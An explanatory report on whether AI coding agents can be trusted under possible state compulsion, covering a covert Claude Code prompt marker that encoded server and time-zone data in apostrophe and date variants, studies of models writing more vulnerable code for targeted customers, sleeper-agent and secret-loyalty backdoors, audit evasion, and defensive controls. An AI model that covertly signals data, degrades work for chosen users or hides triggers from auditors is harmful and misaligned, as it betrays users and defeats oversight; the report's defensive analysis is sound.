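1. It checked whether the user had replaced Anthropic's normal server address with another one. If not, it stopped.
2. It compared the new address with a list of 147 domains and 11 keywords. The domains included Chinese companies, resellers of access to Claude, and every address ending in .cn. The keywords were mostly names associated with Chinese AI developers, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot.
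3. It checked whether the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi.
4. It recorded the results by choosing one of four nearly identical apostrophes for the word "Today's" and by writing the date with hyphens or slashes.

Schmalbach's reproduction shows how this worked:

| Server address | Time zone | Apostrophe | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own | Berlin | Ordinary | 2026-06-30 |
| A reseller on the domain list | Berlin | Curly quotation mark | 2026-06-30 |
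| One containing "deepseek" | Berlin | Modifier letter apostrophe | 2026-06-30 |
| One containing "deepseek" and ending in .cn | Shanghai | Modifier letter prime | 2026/06/30 |

The marker combined one of four apostrophes with one of two date formats, giving eight possible values, or three bits of information. It did not contain the server's address, the user's files or any passwords. But in the code that Thereallo published, the client puts the user's email address, if the client has it, in the same block of information as the marker. A server that received both could connect them, so the marker could still help to identify someone.

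Anthropic had scrambled the two lists with a simple code, so an ordinary text search would not find the names, but anyone who took the program apart could reverse the scrambling. Penligent's *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did* notes that Anthropic's documentation does not make clear whether turning off telemetry also turned off the marker. Turning off telemetry probably left the marker on, because the published functions check the server address but not the telemetry setting.

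### Who was affected, and for how long

The code ran only for people who had set a different server address, so most users, who connected directly to Anthropic, never sent a marked prompt. Even someone in Shanghai who reached Anthropic's normal address through a VPN sent an unmarked one. Some of the people who had changed the address were evading Anthropic's ban on use in China or buying cheap access from resellers, but Anthropic also recommends this setting to companies that run their own gateways. An employee in Shanghai whose company used such a gateway would have sent a prompt marked by slashes in the date. Nobody has published a count of the people affected.

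A marked prompt went first to the server the user had chosen. Anthropic could read the marker only if that server forwarded the prompt. A reseller has to forward prompts to get Claude's answers, but a company running its own model does not. Schmalbach did not record live traffic, and Anthropic has not published what its servers did with the marker.

Thariq Shihipar, an engineer at Anthropic, described the marker as an experiment against resellers and the copying of Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* quotes him as adding that the team had since found stronger protections and had been meaning to remove this one. The motive is believable. Quartz reports that Anthropic has accused entities linked to Alibaba of using roughly 25,000 fraudulent accounts for nearly 28.8 million exchanges with its models in about six weeks.

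Schmalbach found the marker in version 2.1.91, which Anthropic released on April 2, but not in version 2.1.90. Shihipar said the experiment began in March, which may be when the team built the marker. It had been in use for ten weeks before the US export order of June 12, which Malwarebytes suggested might have prompted it. The marker was still present in version 2.1.196, released on June 29, so it lasted about three months.

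Accounts differ on which version removed the marker. Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained* names 2.1.197, and China's official warning implies the same by listing versions only up to 2.1.196. But Shihipar promised full removal in "tomorrow's release", which Penligent takes to mean July 1. Anthropic dates its release notes for *v2.1.197* to June 30 and those for *v2.1.198* to July 1, so 2.1.198 fits that promise better. Neither set of notes mentions the marker, although the second lists more than 30 other changes. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.197* (2026) dates 2.1.197 to June 29, but Schmalbach found on June 30 that 2.1.196 was still current.

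The first-hand analyses show only that 2.1.196 contained the marker and do not cover either of the next two versions. A cautious user therefore had good reason to skip 2.1.197 and install 2.1.198 or later.

### Whether it was a backdoor

On July 8, China's National Vulnerability Database, a platform of the industry ministry, warned of a serious "backdoor" risk in Claude Code versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196. Li and Chen reported for Reuters that the platform said Claude Code could send users' location and "identity-related identifiers" to remote servers without their consent. It advised users to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade, and to monitor their network traffic more closely. Anthropic repeated its explanation and added that it did not allow anyone to use Claude in China.

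The platform was right that Anthropic had not asked for consent. Its claim about location was partly right, since the marker could show that a computer was set to a Chinese time zone. The phrase "identity-related identifiers" is harder to defend, because the marker sorted server addresses into broad categories and did not single out a person or device.

The marker was undisclosed telemetry that Anthropic had deliberately disguised. Schmalbach's term, "covert route fingerprinting", is more accurate than "backdoor", which people usually understand to mean a secret way into a computer. The analysts who examined the code did not find one, and eWeek's *China’s Claude Code Backdoor Warning Deepens Enterprise AI Security Divide* (2026) notes that no public independent audit has shown remote control or theft of source code. The marker would still meet some broader definitions of a backdoor, which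 include any hidden function that changes what a program does.

That is still a serious fault in a program that can run commands on its users' machines. Anthropic could have kept its fraud detection on its own servers, or told users that the client classified unusual server addresses. Secrecy had a purpose, because a reseller who knew about the marker could strip it out. But Thereallo observed that determined opponents could defeat it anyway by changing the server's name or the time zone, so it most reliably caught developers with unusual but legitimate setups.

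China's warning was easier to check than the US case against Kaspersky. It named particular versions, which anyone could download and examine, whereas the US government has never published a spying signature from Kaspersky's software. The warning also followed public analyses and did not depend on secret intelligence. But its political setting was similar. CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026) reports that Alibaba had already told employees that it would ban Claude Code from July 10. Belanger's *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance* (2026) quotes an Alibaba memo that blamed "back-door risks", but also describes another motive, the legal trouble Alibaba could face if Anthropic caught it breaking the terms of use.

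The episode shows how little a compelled developer would have to change, though it is not evidence of compulsion. Adding a foreign ministry's domain to the list would have flagged prompts that passed through that ministry's gateway.

### Why it took three months to find

Conditions for finding the marker were unusually good. Claude Code's program is readable with some effort, the disguise was weak, and thousands of programmers were curious about the product. Also, on March 30 Anthropic had accidentally included a file in version 2.1.88 that let anyone reconstruct the source code, and people copied it more than 40,000 times before the company could contain the leak. It was the second such leak in just over a year, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026).

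The marker appeared three days later, in version 2.1.91. Everyone who studied the leaked code was therefore reading a version that almost certainly did not contain it, and the release notes for 2.1.91 gave them no reason to look again. Anthropic then went through about 100 version numbers in less than three months, more than one a day. A company that wanted to inspect every version before installing it would have needed someone working on this nearly full time.

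A tester who recorded traffic would probably have missed the marker too. Suppose a bank in Frankfurt had tested Claude Code through its own gateway. Every prompt would have contained the ordinary sentence, because the bank's address was not on the list and its computers were not set to Chinese time. To find the marker, the bank would have had to imitate a Chinese user or a listed reseller and then examine the individual characters, since the altered text looks normal on a screen.

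Comparing versions was the most promising method. Schmalbach's comparison shows that the line supplying the date was plain text in version 2.1.90 and a call to a new function in 2.1.91. An automated comparison could have flagged that line on the day of release, but a person would still have had to recognise it as suspicious among many ordinary changes.

Anthropic promised to remove the code almost as soon as people complained, and other developers now know that users may find and publicise such a function. The risk of exposure is a stronger deterrent when everyone downloads the same client, and a much weaker one when a special version is sent to one customer. If Anthropic had made the same change on its servers, an outside inspector would have had no code to examine.

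## What testing the model can prove

Even a thorough check of an agent's client reveals little about the model that directs it. A developer acting on a state's orders could alter the model's weights without changing the client, so a customer would have to test the model to find the change.

### Why weights cannot be read like source code

A reviewer can usually work out why a programmer wrote a line of source code, but nobody writes a model's weights. Training starts with more or less random numbers and uses an enormous number of examples to adjust them slightly until the model's answers improve. Each number contributes a little to many unrelated abilities, so a reviewer cannot find the part that writes login pages and check it for mistakes. A customer who downloads the weights can see every number but still has to run the model to find out what it does.

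Models also adjust to their prompts. A model told that the user is a child will probably use simpler words. In the same way, a model could write sound code for almost everybody and flawed code when a certain organization, subject or date appears. This condition has no separate place in the model's file, unlike a condition in a program's code, and it may not show until the cue appears.

*AI Integrity*, from the think tank IAPS, distinguishes three kinds of planted behaviour. A general political bias is fairly easy to find with ordinary testing. A backdoor stays inactive until its cue appears. A model with a secret loyalty needs no fixed cue and would look for opportunities to help a particular person or state in any work it did. IAPS thought current models were not yet capable of the most sophisticated loyalties but might be soon.

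Finding a backdoor in a Chinese model would not prove that China, or even the developer, had put it there, because outsiders can also tamper with training data. According to IAPS, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training, and the resulting R1 model had a weakness that let users get around its safeguards.

### Booz Allen's trials of Chinese coding models

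In May 2026 the US government contractor Booz Allen Hamilton tested whether Chinese models write worse code for American officials. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) covers four Chinese models (Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The basic method was good. The testers gave each model the same programming task and changed only a phrase in the instructions about whom the code was for. In four of the eight tasks, the model had to write a new program, such as a console for managing user accounts. In three it had to add a feature to an existing program, and in one it had to find ten flaws that the testers had planted. The 27 versions of the instructions mentioned, among others, a US federal agency, a Chinese government agency and a bank in Tibet, with a football fan site and a local restaurant as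 neutral controls. Models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the testers repeated important tests up to 15 times.

When the instructions mentioned a US agency, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score, which measures exploitable flaws in the code it wrote, rose by 130 percent. MiniMax's and DeepSeek's scores rose less, one by 20 percent and the other by 5 percent. Kimi's score did not change, and Claude's fell by 18 percent. Kimi also had the lowest overall score of the five models, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. Booz Allen, which ran the test, recommends banning Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure, which would exclude Kimi even though it did best in this part of the test.

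The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* gives no margins of error, and a rise of 5 percent could easily be chance. Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of the 3,389 runs for flaws and attributes the gap to refusals. That leaves about 200 scored runs per model, divided among many sets of instructions and several tasks. If a model refuses some tasks for one customer but not for another, the testers are also comparing different mixes of tasks, which can distort the result.

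The missing controls are a bigger problem. Nobody can tell whether Qwen3-Coder singles out American officials without knowing how it treats other officials. Booz Allen had instructions mentioning a Chinese government agency, and a matched pair of longer prompts for engineers at a Chinese state telecom company and an American one, but it published no flaw scores for any of these. If the code for the Chinese agency was just as bad, Qwen3-Coder may do worse when a prompt mentions any government.

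Booz Allen also measured how often the models refused requests to build or check tools for US government work on subjects sensitive in China. MiniMax refused 80 percent of the time, Qwen3-Coder 54 percent, Kimi 32 percent, DeepSeek 8 percent and Claude 2 percent. This test had a better control, because most of the requests were paired with a similar one about Russia. For instance, a request for a tool to detect Chinese state hackers was paired with a request for one to detect Russian state hackers. A model that accepts only the second has no general objection to helping US agencies.

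However, Booz Allen's own figure of 8 percent for DeepSeek contradicts its claim that every Chinese model refused the China version "in all cases". Two of the eleven China requests also had no Russian counterpart. One was for a messaging app for Uyghurs abroad, and the other was for a whistleblower app, the kind of request Booz Allen prints as the example beside its chart.

Booz Allen sells AI evaluation and government technology services, and it uses the report to promote its testing platform along with the ban. It states plainly in the report that it found no backdoors and has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose. It was less careful in its press release, where it announced that the Chinese models had "obfuscated vulnerable code" (Booz Allen, 2026). That wording suggests an effort to hide something.

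### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek

The security company CrowdStrike had already run a larger experiment of this kind on DeepSeek-R1. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes how the testers combined 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer and ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 runs per model. They used the downloaded weights, so filters on DeepSeek's servers could not have affected the answers.

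R1's answers contained vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when the prompt didn't describe the customer, and 27.2 percent of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 percent, though 43 percent is closer. Each description had only 250 runs, so chance could move a figure by about five percentage points in either direction, and the worst of 121 results is usually inflated by chance. But chance is unlikely to explain why the descriptions that CrowdStrike singles out as significantly worse mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, all subjects that Beijing restricts.

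In a follow-up, R1 built a complete website for a Uyghur group but left out any check that visitors had logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. Every repetition had severe flaws. When CrowdStrike asked for a football fan site instead, the flaws were much milder.

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested that training R1 to follow the Communist Party's values might have taught the model to associate these groups with bad things, and that its code got worse as a result. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment when narrow training changes a model's behaviour in areas the trainers did not intend.

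In one of CrowdStrike's examples, R1's code for a Tibetan bank was not valid in the programming language it was supposed to use. Chinese intelligence has an obvious interest in Tibetan and Uyghur organizations, but a program that doesn't run is of little use to a spy, so this example makes CrowdStrike's explanation more convincing. CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in software risks, although its conclusion here is less alarming than it could have been.

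### What the US government's evaluations measured

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those using leading American models to obey malicious instructions that outsiders had planted in their work. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away passwords. With a common jailbreak, the same model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

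This looks like ordinary weakness. A state that wanted private access would have little reason to make a model easy to hijack, because anyone could exploit the flaw, including criminals and American intelligence. Not all Chinese models share this weakness. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, a model from a Beijing company. Attacks tailored to the model did succeed, but they took more attempts than attacks on other open-weight models and fewer than attacks on the American closed models.

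CAISI's test of another Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, shows how much a result can depend on the prompt. The model agreed with about 26 percent of Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7 percent in English. A tester who knew only English would have missed most of this behaviour. Booz Allen tested in Mandarin too but has so far published only its English findings.

CAISI published results on the capability and cost of DeepSeek V4-Pro, which Booz Allen also tested, and put the model about eight months behind the best American ones. A less capable model will tend to write more flawed code for everybody, but lower capability cannot explain why its code would get worse when the customer is American.

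The Commerce Department has a stake in these results. When it released the first evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The favourable findings about GLM-5.2 suggest that CAISI's staff are also willing to publish results that do not suit this message. The centre has since changed its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists possible backdoors in foreign systems among the things the centre should assess, but none of these four sets of published findings includes a search for them.

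### Intent, side effect or ordinary weakness

| Result | Most likely explanation | A test that could change this view |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models refuse subjects that Beijing restricts | Intent to censor | Compare the model with a version from before its training on content rules |
| DeepSeek-R1 writes worse code for Tibetans and Uyghurs | Side effect of training | Check whether the flaws would help an attacker or just break the program |
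| Qwen3-Coder writes worse code for a US agency | Unclear | Repeat the tasks for Chinese, German and Indian agencies |
| Older DeepSeek agents are easy to hijack | Ordinary weakness | See whether one unusual instruction works far better than the rest |

The refusals are the only result that clearly reflects someone's intention. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and some models' refusals cited Chinese restrictions. This shows an intent to censor, which is very different from an intent to sabotage a customer's software.

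Some models also print their reasoning before they answer, which can help separate the explanations. In one of Booz Allen's examples, MiniMax M2.5 recalled a rule against helping with military systems, considered whether to refuse, and then wrote code that relied on six software components that did not exist. Booz Allen treats such cases as models quietly degrading their work. The example fits a side effect at least as well, because the rule covered military work in general and a missing component is easy to notice. But printed reasoning may leave out part of what drives a model's answer, so an innocent explanation there would not prove that the fault was unintended.

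Flaws planted for later use should look different from careless ones. The program would still work, and the attacker would probably know how to find the flaw from outside. If researchers saw Qwen3-Coder repeatedly produce the same subtle weakness for US agencies and for nobody else, sabotage would become much more plausible. Proving who intended it would probably require evidence from training records or from people at the company.

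A hospital that has already installed a faulty login page is equally exposed whether the fault came from a side effect or from sabotage, but the cause affects how much further tests can reassure it. Obvious test words tend to trigger a side effect, while a competent saboteur would choose a cue that testers were unlikely to try.

### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose a city government is considering an agent for its IT department. It picks 3,000 requests at random from last year's work and has the agent carry them out on isolated machines. Experts check the results and find nothing harmful.

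If the true rate of harmful results is *p*, the chance of getting 3,000 clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.001. The city can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate on similar requests is below about one in a thousand. Statisticians approximate this limit by dividing three by the number of clean tests.

Even with this result, the city could get almost 20 harmful results a month if it makes 20,000 requests and the true rate is just under the limit. The calculation also assumes that the experts recognise every harmful result, and Booz Allen reported that standard security scanners often missed the flaws in its tests. If the experts catch only half, the limit doubles to 0.2 percent. Running 600 requests five times each would be weaker evidence than running 3,000 different ones, because the repetitions add no new situations.

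Suppose the model does harm every time a certain cue appears, and the cue appears in one request in a million. The chance that the 3,000 tests include the cue is about 0.3 percent. The city would need about three million tests to have a 95 percent chance of including it. The limit of 0.1 percent would still be correct, since one in a million is far below it, but in that one request the agent could open the city's water system to an attacker. And if the cue never occurred in last year's work, perhaps because it depends on a future event, no number of tests drawn from that work would find it.

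Testers are more likely to find targeted behaviour if they choose prompts deliberately than if they sample at random. The city could try its own name, the names of its suppliers, other languages and requests about sensitive systems, much as Booz Allen and CrowdStrike varied the customer. But this method finds only the cues that somebody thinks to test, and a cue could be a combination of ordinary details.

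### The 2022 proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Better testing cannot remove this limit entirely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor that no realistic tester would find. The proof concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, for example by marking loan applications as approved or refused.

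One part of the proof covers a tester who can only send inputs to the model and read its answers. It applies to any classifier and relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but nobody can practically forge without a secret key. Only someone with the key can produce an input that sets off the backdoor, so the tester cannot feasibly find an input on which the altered and original models give different answers. This assumes that secure signatures exist and that the tester has limited computing power. Most internet security depends on similar assumptions.

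The other part shows that, for certain training methods, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has the weights, the model's design and the training data. The trainer can follow the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers the procedure uses. This part applies less widely because its proof covers only specific methods that learn from randomly chosen features, and those methods are much simpler than the ones used to train Kimi or Claude.

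The paper rules out any method that can find every possible backdoor just by questioning a model, so a customer should not believe an evaluator who claims to have one. It doesn't show that every backdoor in a large language model would escape an inspector who had the weights, or that anyone has planted one. To use a signature-based backdoor, an attacker also has to get the right input to the model, which is easy if an agent reads email from strangers and much harder if it works only with its owner's files.

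### Detection research since "Sleeper Agents"

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insert flaws when it gave 2024. This behaviour survived the usual safety training. Training the models against prompts that provoked bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise their cue more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find. Because the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, the study showed that safety training might not remove a backdoor, but it did not show that any product contained one.

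Researchers later tested whether auditors could discover a planted behaviour without knowing what it was. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. Teams with the weights and the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 to favour a particular party under specific conditions. They found that audits based on questioning alone could miss this loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* concludes that people can already train such loyalties into open-weight models.

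*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes a similar but accidental case in an American product, Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, the model was found to be consulting Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. xAI said it had not intended this and that the behaviour came from the model's knowledge of who had made it, but users had no warning of it.

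These experiments show that open-weight models have an advantage in audits, which people can overlook because of the models' country of origin. A customer who downloads Kimi can give any auditor the weights, though probably not the training data, while one who rents Claude or GPT can usually only let an auditor question the model, which is the weakest form of access.

Researchers have also begun to translate a model's internal activity into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe the numbers inside another as it works, and a second to rebuild those numbers from the description. If the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, the description must have captured some of the information in them. In a benchmark with deliberately misaligned models, automated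 auditors did better with this tool and could succeed without the training data. But the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward true or complete descriptions, so a fluent explanation can still be wrong.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's tools for studying how models work internally now support some of the monitors the company runs on its products, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic's interpretability team has also shifted from its long-standing aim of explaining models completely to safety work that could produce useful results within about 18 months. Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reported a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. A customer therefore cannot expect anyone to read a model's weights like source code in the near future.

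Simpler monitoring may be getting harder. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so the written reasoning that helped Booz Allen could become less informative. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

Developers have the best access to their models, but their assessments still leave room for doubt. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic judges the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment in its models to be low, but lists as a limitation that misbehaviour tied to particular contexts might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. IAPS describes four defences, all of which it considers underdeveloped: testing the model, securing the developer's systems, checking the training data and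 blocking harmful actions while a model is in use.

### Why a hosted model may differ from the one tested

Test results apply to the specific copy of a model that evaluators tested. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers. It warns that the same tests could give different results on Z.ai's hosted service, especially for security. Booz Allen tested both hosted and local copies but did not publish separate results for them.

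A host can change a model's behaviour without retraining it. It can add instructions to the prompt, filter the answers, run a compressed version to save money, or pass some requests to a different model, as Anthropic openly does with requests that Fable's classifier blocks. A host under a secret order could do the same to a single customer without announcing it, and still send the tested model's answers to anyone who looked like an evaluator.

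Anthropic acknowledges in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) that users cannot currently check which model has answered them. Comparing answers statistically may expose a crude substitution but can miss a subtle or occasional one. Anthropic and its academic partners have built a prototype called FlashProve, in which the host commits to a particular model, then supplies a cryptographic proof that this model produced a given answer. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times, far too much for everyday use.

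If costs fall, customers could ask for proofs of a random sample of answers. That would probably expose a host that ran a different model for weeks, but checking one answer in a hundred would give only a 1 percent chance of catching a single altered reply. A proof would also not show whether the committed model was safe. Customers could apply earlier test results to the hosted model with more confidence, but any backdoor those tests missed would remain.

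## Limiting what a compelled developer could do

No test can rule out a rare hidden behaviour in a model, and a host can change the model after the tests. But an organization can reduce the damage either could do by limiting what the agent can read, alter and send. Security teams already use most of these limits against hackers and honest mistakes, and the same limits work against a compelled developer, provided the developer doesn't operate them. For example, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Anthropic supplies both Claude Code's approval prompts and the classifier that replaces them in auto mode. Both help when an agent misunderstands its task, but a developer under a sabotage order could switch them off.

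Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice in August 2026, after several incidents in which agents did things nobody had asked for. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC told organizations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or agent, and to separate the environment where the agent runs from the service that runs the model. A customer worried about compulsion needs the same separation, although the NCSC was not writing about compulsion.

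| Measure | Harms it reduces | Cost in usefulness | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, short-lived permissions | Data collection, sabotage | Setup for each task; the agent stops when it needs something new | Harm within the permitted task |
| Isolated machine | Data collection, sabotage | Tasks that need other systems fail | Flaws in the work that people copy out |
| Limits on outgoing connections | Data collection | Little or no web browsing; a list to maintain | The connection to the model's host |
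| Human approval of irreversible actions | Sabotage | Waiting for a person | Careless approvals and subtle flaws |
| Delayed updates | Sabotage or data collection through a changed client | Later fixes and features | Changes on the host's servers |
| Logs held by the customer | Data collection and sabotage, by revealing them afterwards | Storage and staff time | Whatever the host does with the prompts |
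| Self-hosted weights | Data collection, withdrawal, and sabotage ordered after release | Hardware, staff and often a weaker model | Behaviour already in the weights |
| Second supplier | Withdrawal, and sabotage if it checks the first supplier's work | Two systems to maintain and test | An order or fault that affects both |

### Permissions, isolated machines and connections

The agent that repaired the online shop's server fault needed to read one service's error logs, edit its configuration and restart it. It did not need access to the customer database or the power to create accounts. The shop could give the agent its own identity with only the necessary rights, and credentials that expire when the repair ends. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain,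 recommends this approach.

Short credential lifetimes also limit the value of stored data. If a password reaches the host in a prompt and expires that night, a state that demands the host's records a week later can't use it. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes a further precaution, in which a proxy (a program that passes on the agent's requests) adds the credential to each request, so the agent never sees it.

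The NCSC also says that agents should always run in a sandbox, an environment that controls which files, machines and networks they can reach. Its advice sets out four levels of network restriction, from unrestricted access to a locally hosted model with no external network. An organization that cannot use the strictest level can block all connections except those on a list. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation.

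Krebs on Security describes the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", a rule of thumb that an agent is open to data theft if it combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) recommends splitting work into parts that each lack at least one of the three. This protects well against a thief who has to trick the agent with a planted message. But a compelled host can write the agent's instructions itself, and it already receives the prompts because a hosted model always needs a connection to its host. The customer can then restrict only the private data, so removing names and passwords from the logs before the agent reads them may achieve more than a firewall.

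### What human approval is worth

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want a person to approve any action that has a high impact or is hard to reverse, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. They also want the people who design or run the system, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval.

People review permission prompts poorly when the prompts come too often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of them. Anthropic also commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers, who did not know which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.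 Auto mode's classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

Engineers may take more care with their employer's servers than the testers did, since the testers were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also used these figures to justify a change it wanted to make. But the decline over a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit, which suggests asking for permission less often. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude asked them to approve, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Part of that gap probably reflects disagreements about how to do the work, but people clearly push back on substantial decisions.

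An organization can therefore require approval only for the few actions it could not undo, and enforce that requirement outside the agent. A database can refuse to delete records until a second employee confirms, whatever the agent's client displays. The agent also spends less time waiting for approval. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes a user whose agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three proposed code changes. Requiring approval for every command would have made that impossible, but the agent could have done the same work on a copy of the code, and an engineer could have reviewed the result in the morning.

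Approval does little to prevent data collection. In auto mode, Claude Code lets the agent read files without a classifier check because reading changes nothing on the computer. But with a hosted model, reading a file usually means sending its contents to the host.

### Updates, logs and a second supplier

The attacker who hijacked the coding assistant Cline sent out a malicious package as an official update. A customer who waits a week before installing updates gives other people time to discover a malicious one. Waiting doesn't help if nobody discovers the problem that week, and the hidden marker in Claude Code went unnoticed for about three months. Waiting also cannot protect a customer who is singled out for a special version, or stop changes to a hosted model. A compelled developer could also describe its update as an urgent security fix, which administrators will want to install at once.

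The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends being able to return to a version of the agent known to behave well. A customer can do this without help if they have a saved copy of the client or of downloaded weights, but they need the host's cooperation to get back an earlier hosted model.

Logs help an organization discover harm and repair it. Turner reports that the NCSC wants organizations to keep the agent's transcripts and records of access and network traffic, ideally in a form nobody can alter. The records kept by the customer's own servers matter most, because the developer's client may produce the transcript. They could show that an agent opened 4,000 customer files while repairing one service. The NCSC also expects organizations to be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its connection to the model. Its earlier advice, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC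 Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, was that an agent whose actions an organization cannot understand, monitor or contain "is not ready for deployment".

None of these measures keeps an agent running when its host withdraws it, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026. An organization therefore also needs a second supplier, and has to try the replacement on real work occasionally, because instructions and tools written for one model may work badly with another. Using two American suppliers protects a customer against a failure at one company, but the US government could give both the same order. A supplier in another country, or an open-weight model that the customer has already downloaded, is a more independent backup, even if less capable.

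The second model can also check the first one's work. The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests using redundant agents to validate each other's outputs. If the two models come from unrelated developers, a deliberate flaw has to get past a model that the saboteur did not train, although both models could miss the same subtle mistake. However, using a second hosted model means sending the customer's data to a second company.

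### Four ways to run the same agent

Suppose the online shop is German and holds records on 200,000 customers. A foreign state orders the developer of the shop's agent to copy customer data, install a backdoor on the shop's servers, and finally cut the shop off.

**A developer-hosted agent with broad access** has an administrator's credentials, so it can read all 200,000 records while it diagnoses a fault and add an account for an intruder during the repair. The developer can then refuse the shop's connections. All three orders succeed, and the shop's best hope is to notice the new account in its logs.

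**The same agent with narrow access.** The agent now gets only the day's error logs, which concern 300 customers and have the customers' names removed. It proposes a configuration change, and an engineer reviews and installs it. The state learns little about the customers, and it can get into the servers only if the proposed change contains a flaw that the engineer overlooks. The state can have the service cut off as easily as before, but the shop would lose a repair tool rather than the administrator of all its systems.

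**An open-weight model hosted by a domestic provider.** The shop keeps the narrow permissions but rents the model from a German company. That company runs the model, so the developer receives none of the prompts and cannot switch the model off. If the company drops the model, the shop can look for another provider that hosts the same weights. The order to plant a backdoor comes too late unless the developer prepared for it before releasing the weights.

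The German provider could also receive orders, but only from a government that already has power over the shop and could demand the records from it directly. The main added risk is that the provider might have to hand over data without telling the shop. If an American cloud company owns the provider, US authorities could also obtain the data with a warrant, so the shop has to check who owns the provider as well as where its servers are.

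The shop can run an open-weight model on its own machine, with no internet connection, so that no outside company receives the prompts or can stop the service. The shop then has to buy and maintain hardware large enough for the model, and the agent cannot look up current documentation. An engineer also has to carry the logs to the machine and bring the repair back. If the agent could log in to the shop's public servers, it could still send data out through them.

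Narrowing the permissions reduces this shop's exposure to data collection and sabotage the most, and it doesn't require a new supplier. Moving to the German provider mainly protects against withdrawal of the service, and it also keeps the remaining data from the developer. Going offline after that protects the shop against only one more company, at a high price. It makes more sense for a defence ministry, whose questions to the model may themselves be secret.

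### What local hosting leaves in the weights

Local hosting removes the connection that a developer needs to collect prompts or withdraw the service, but a customer who downloads the weights also downloads any behaviour hidden in them. If the developer trained a model to write weak login code for a certain kind of customer, the model would still do so on an isolated machine. The flaw would then reach a live server when an engineer installed the code there.

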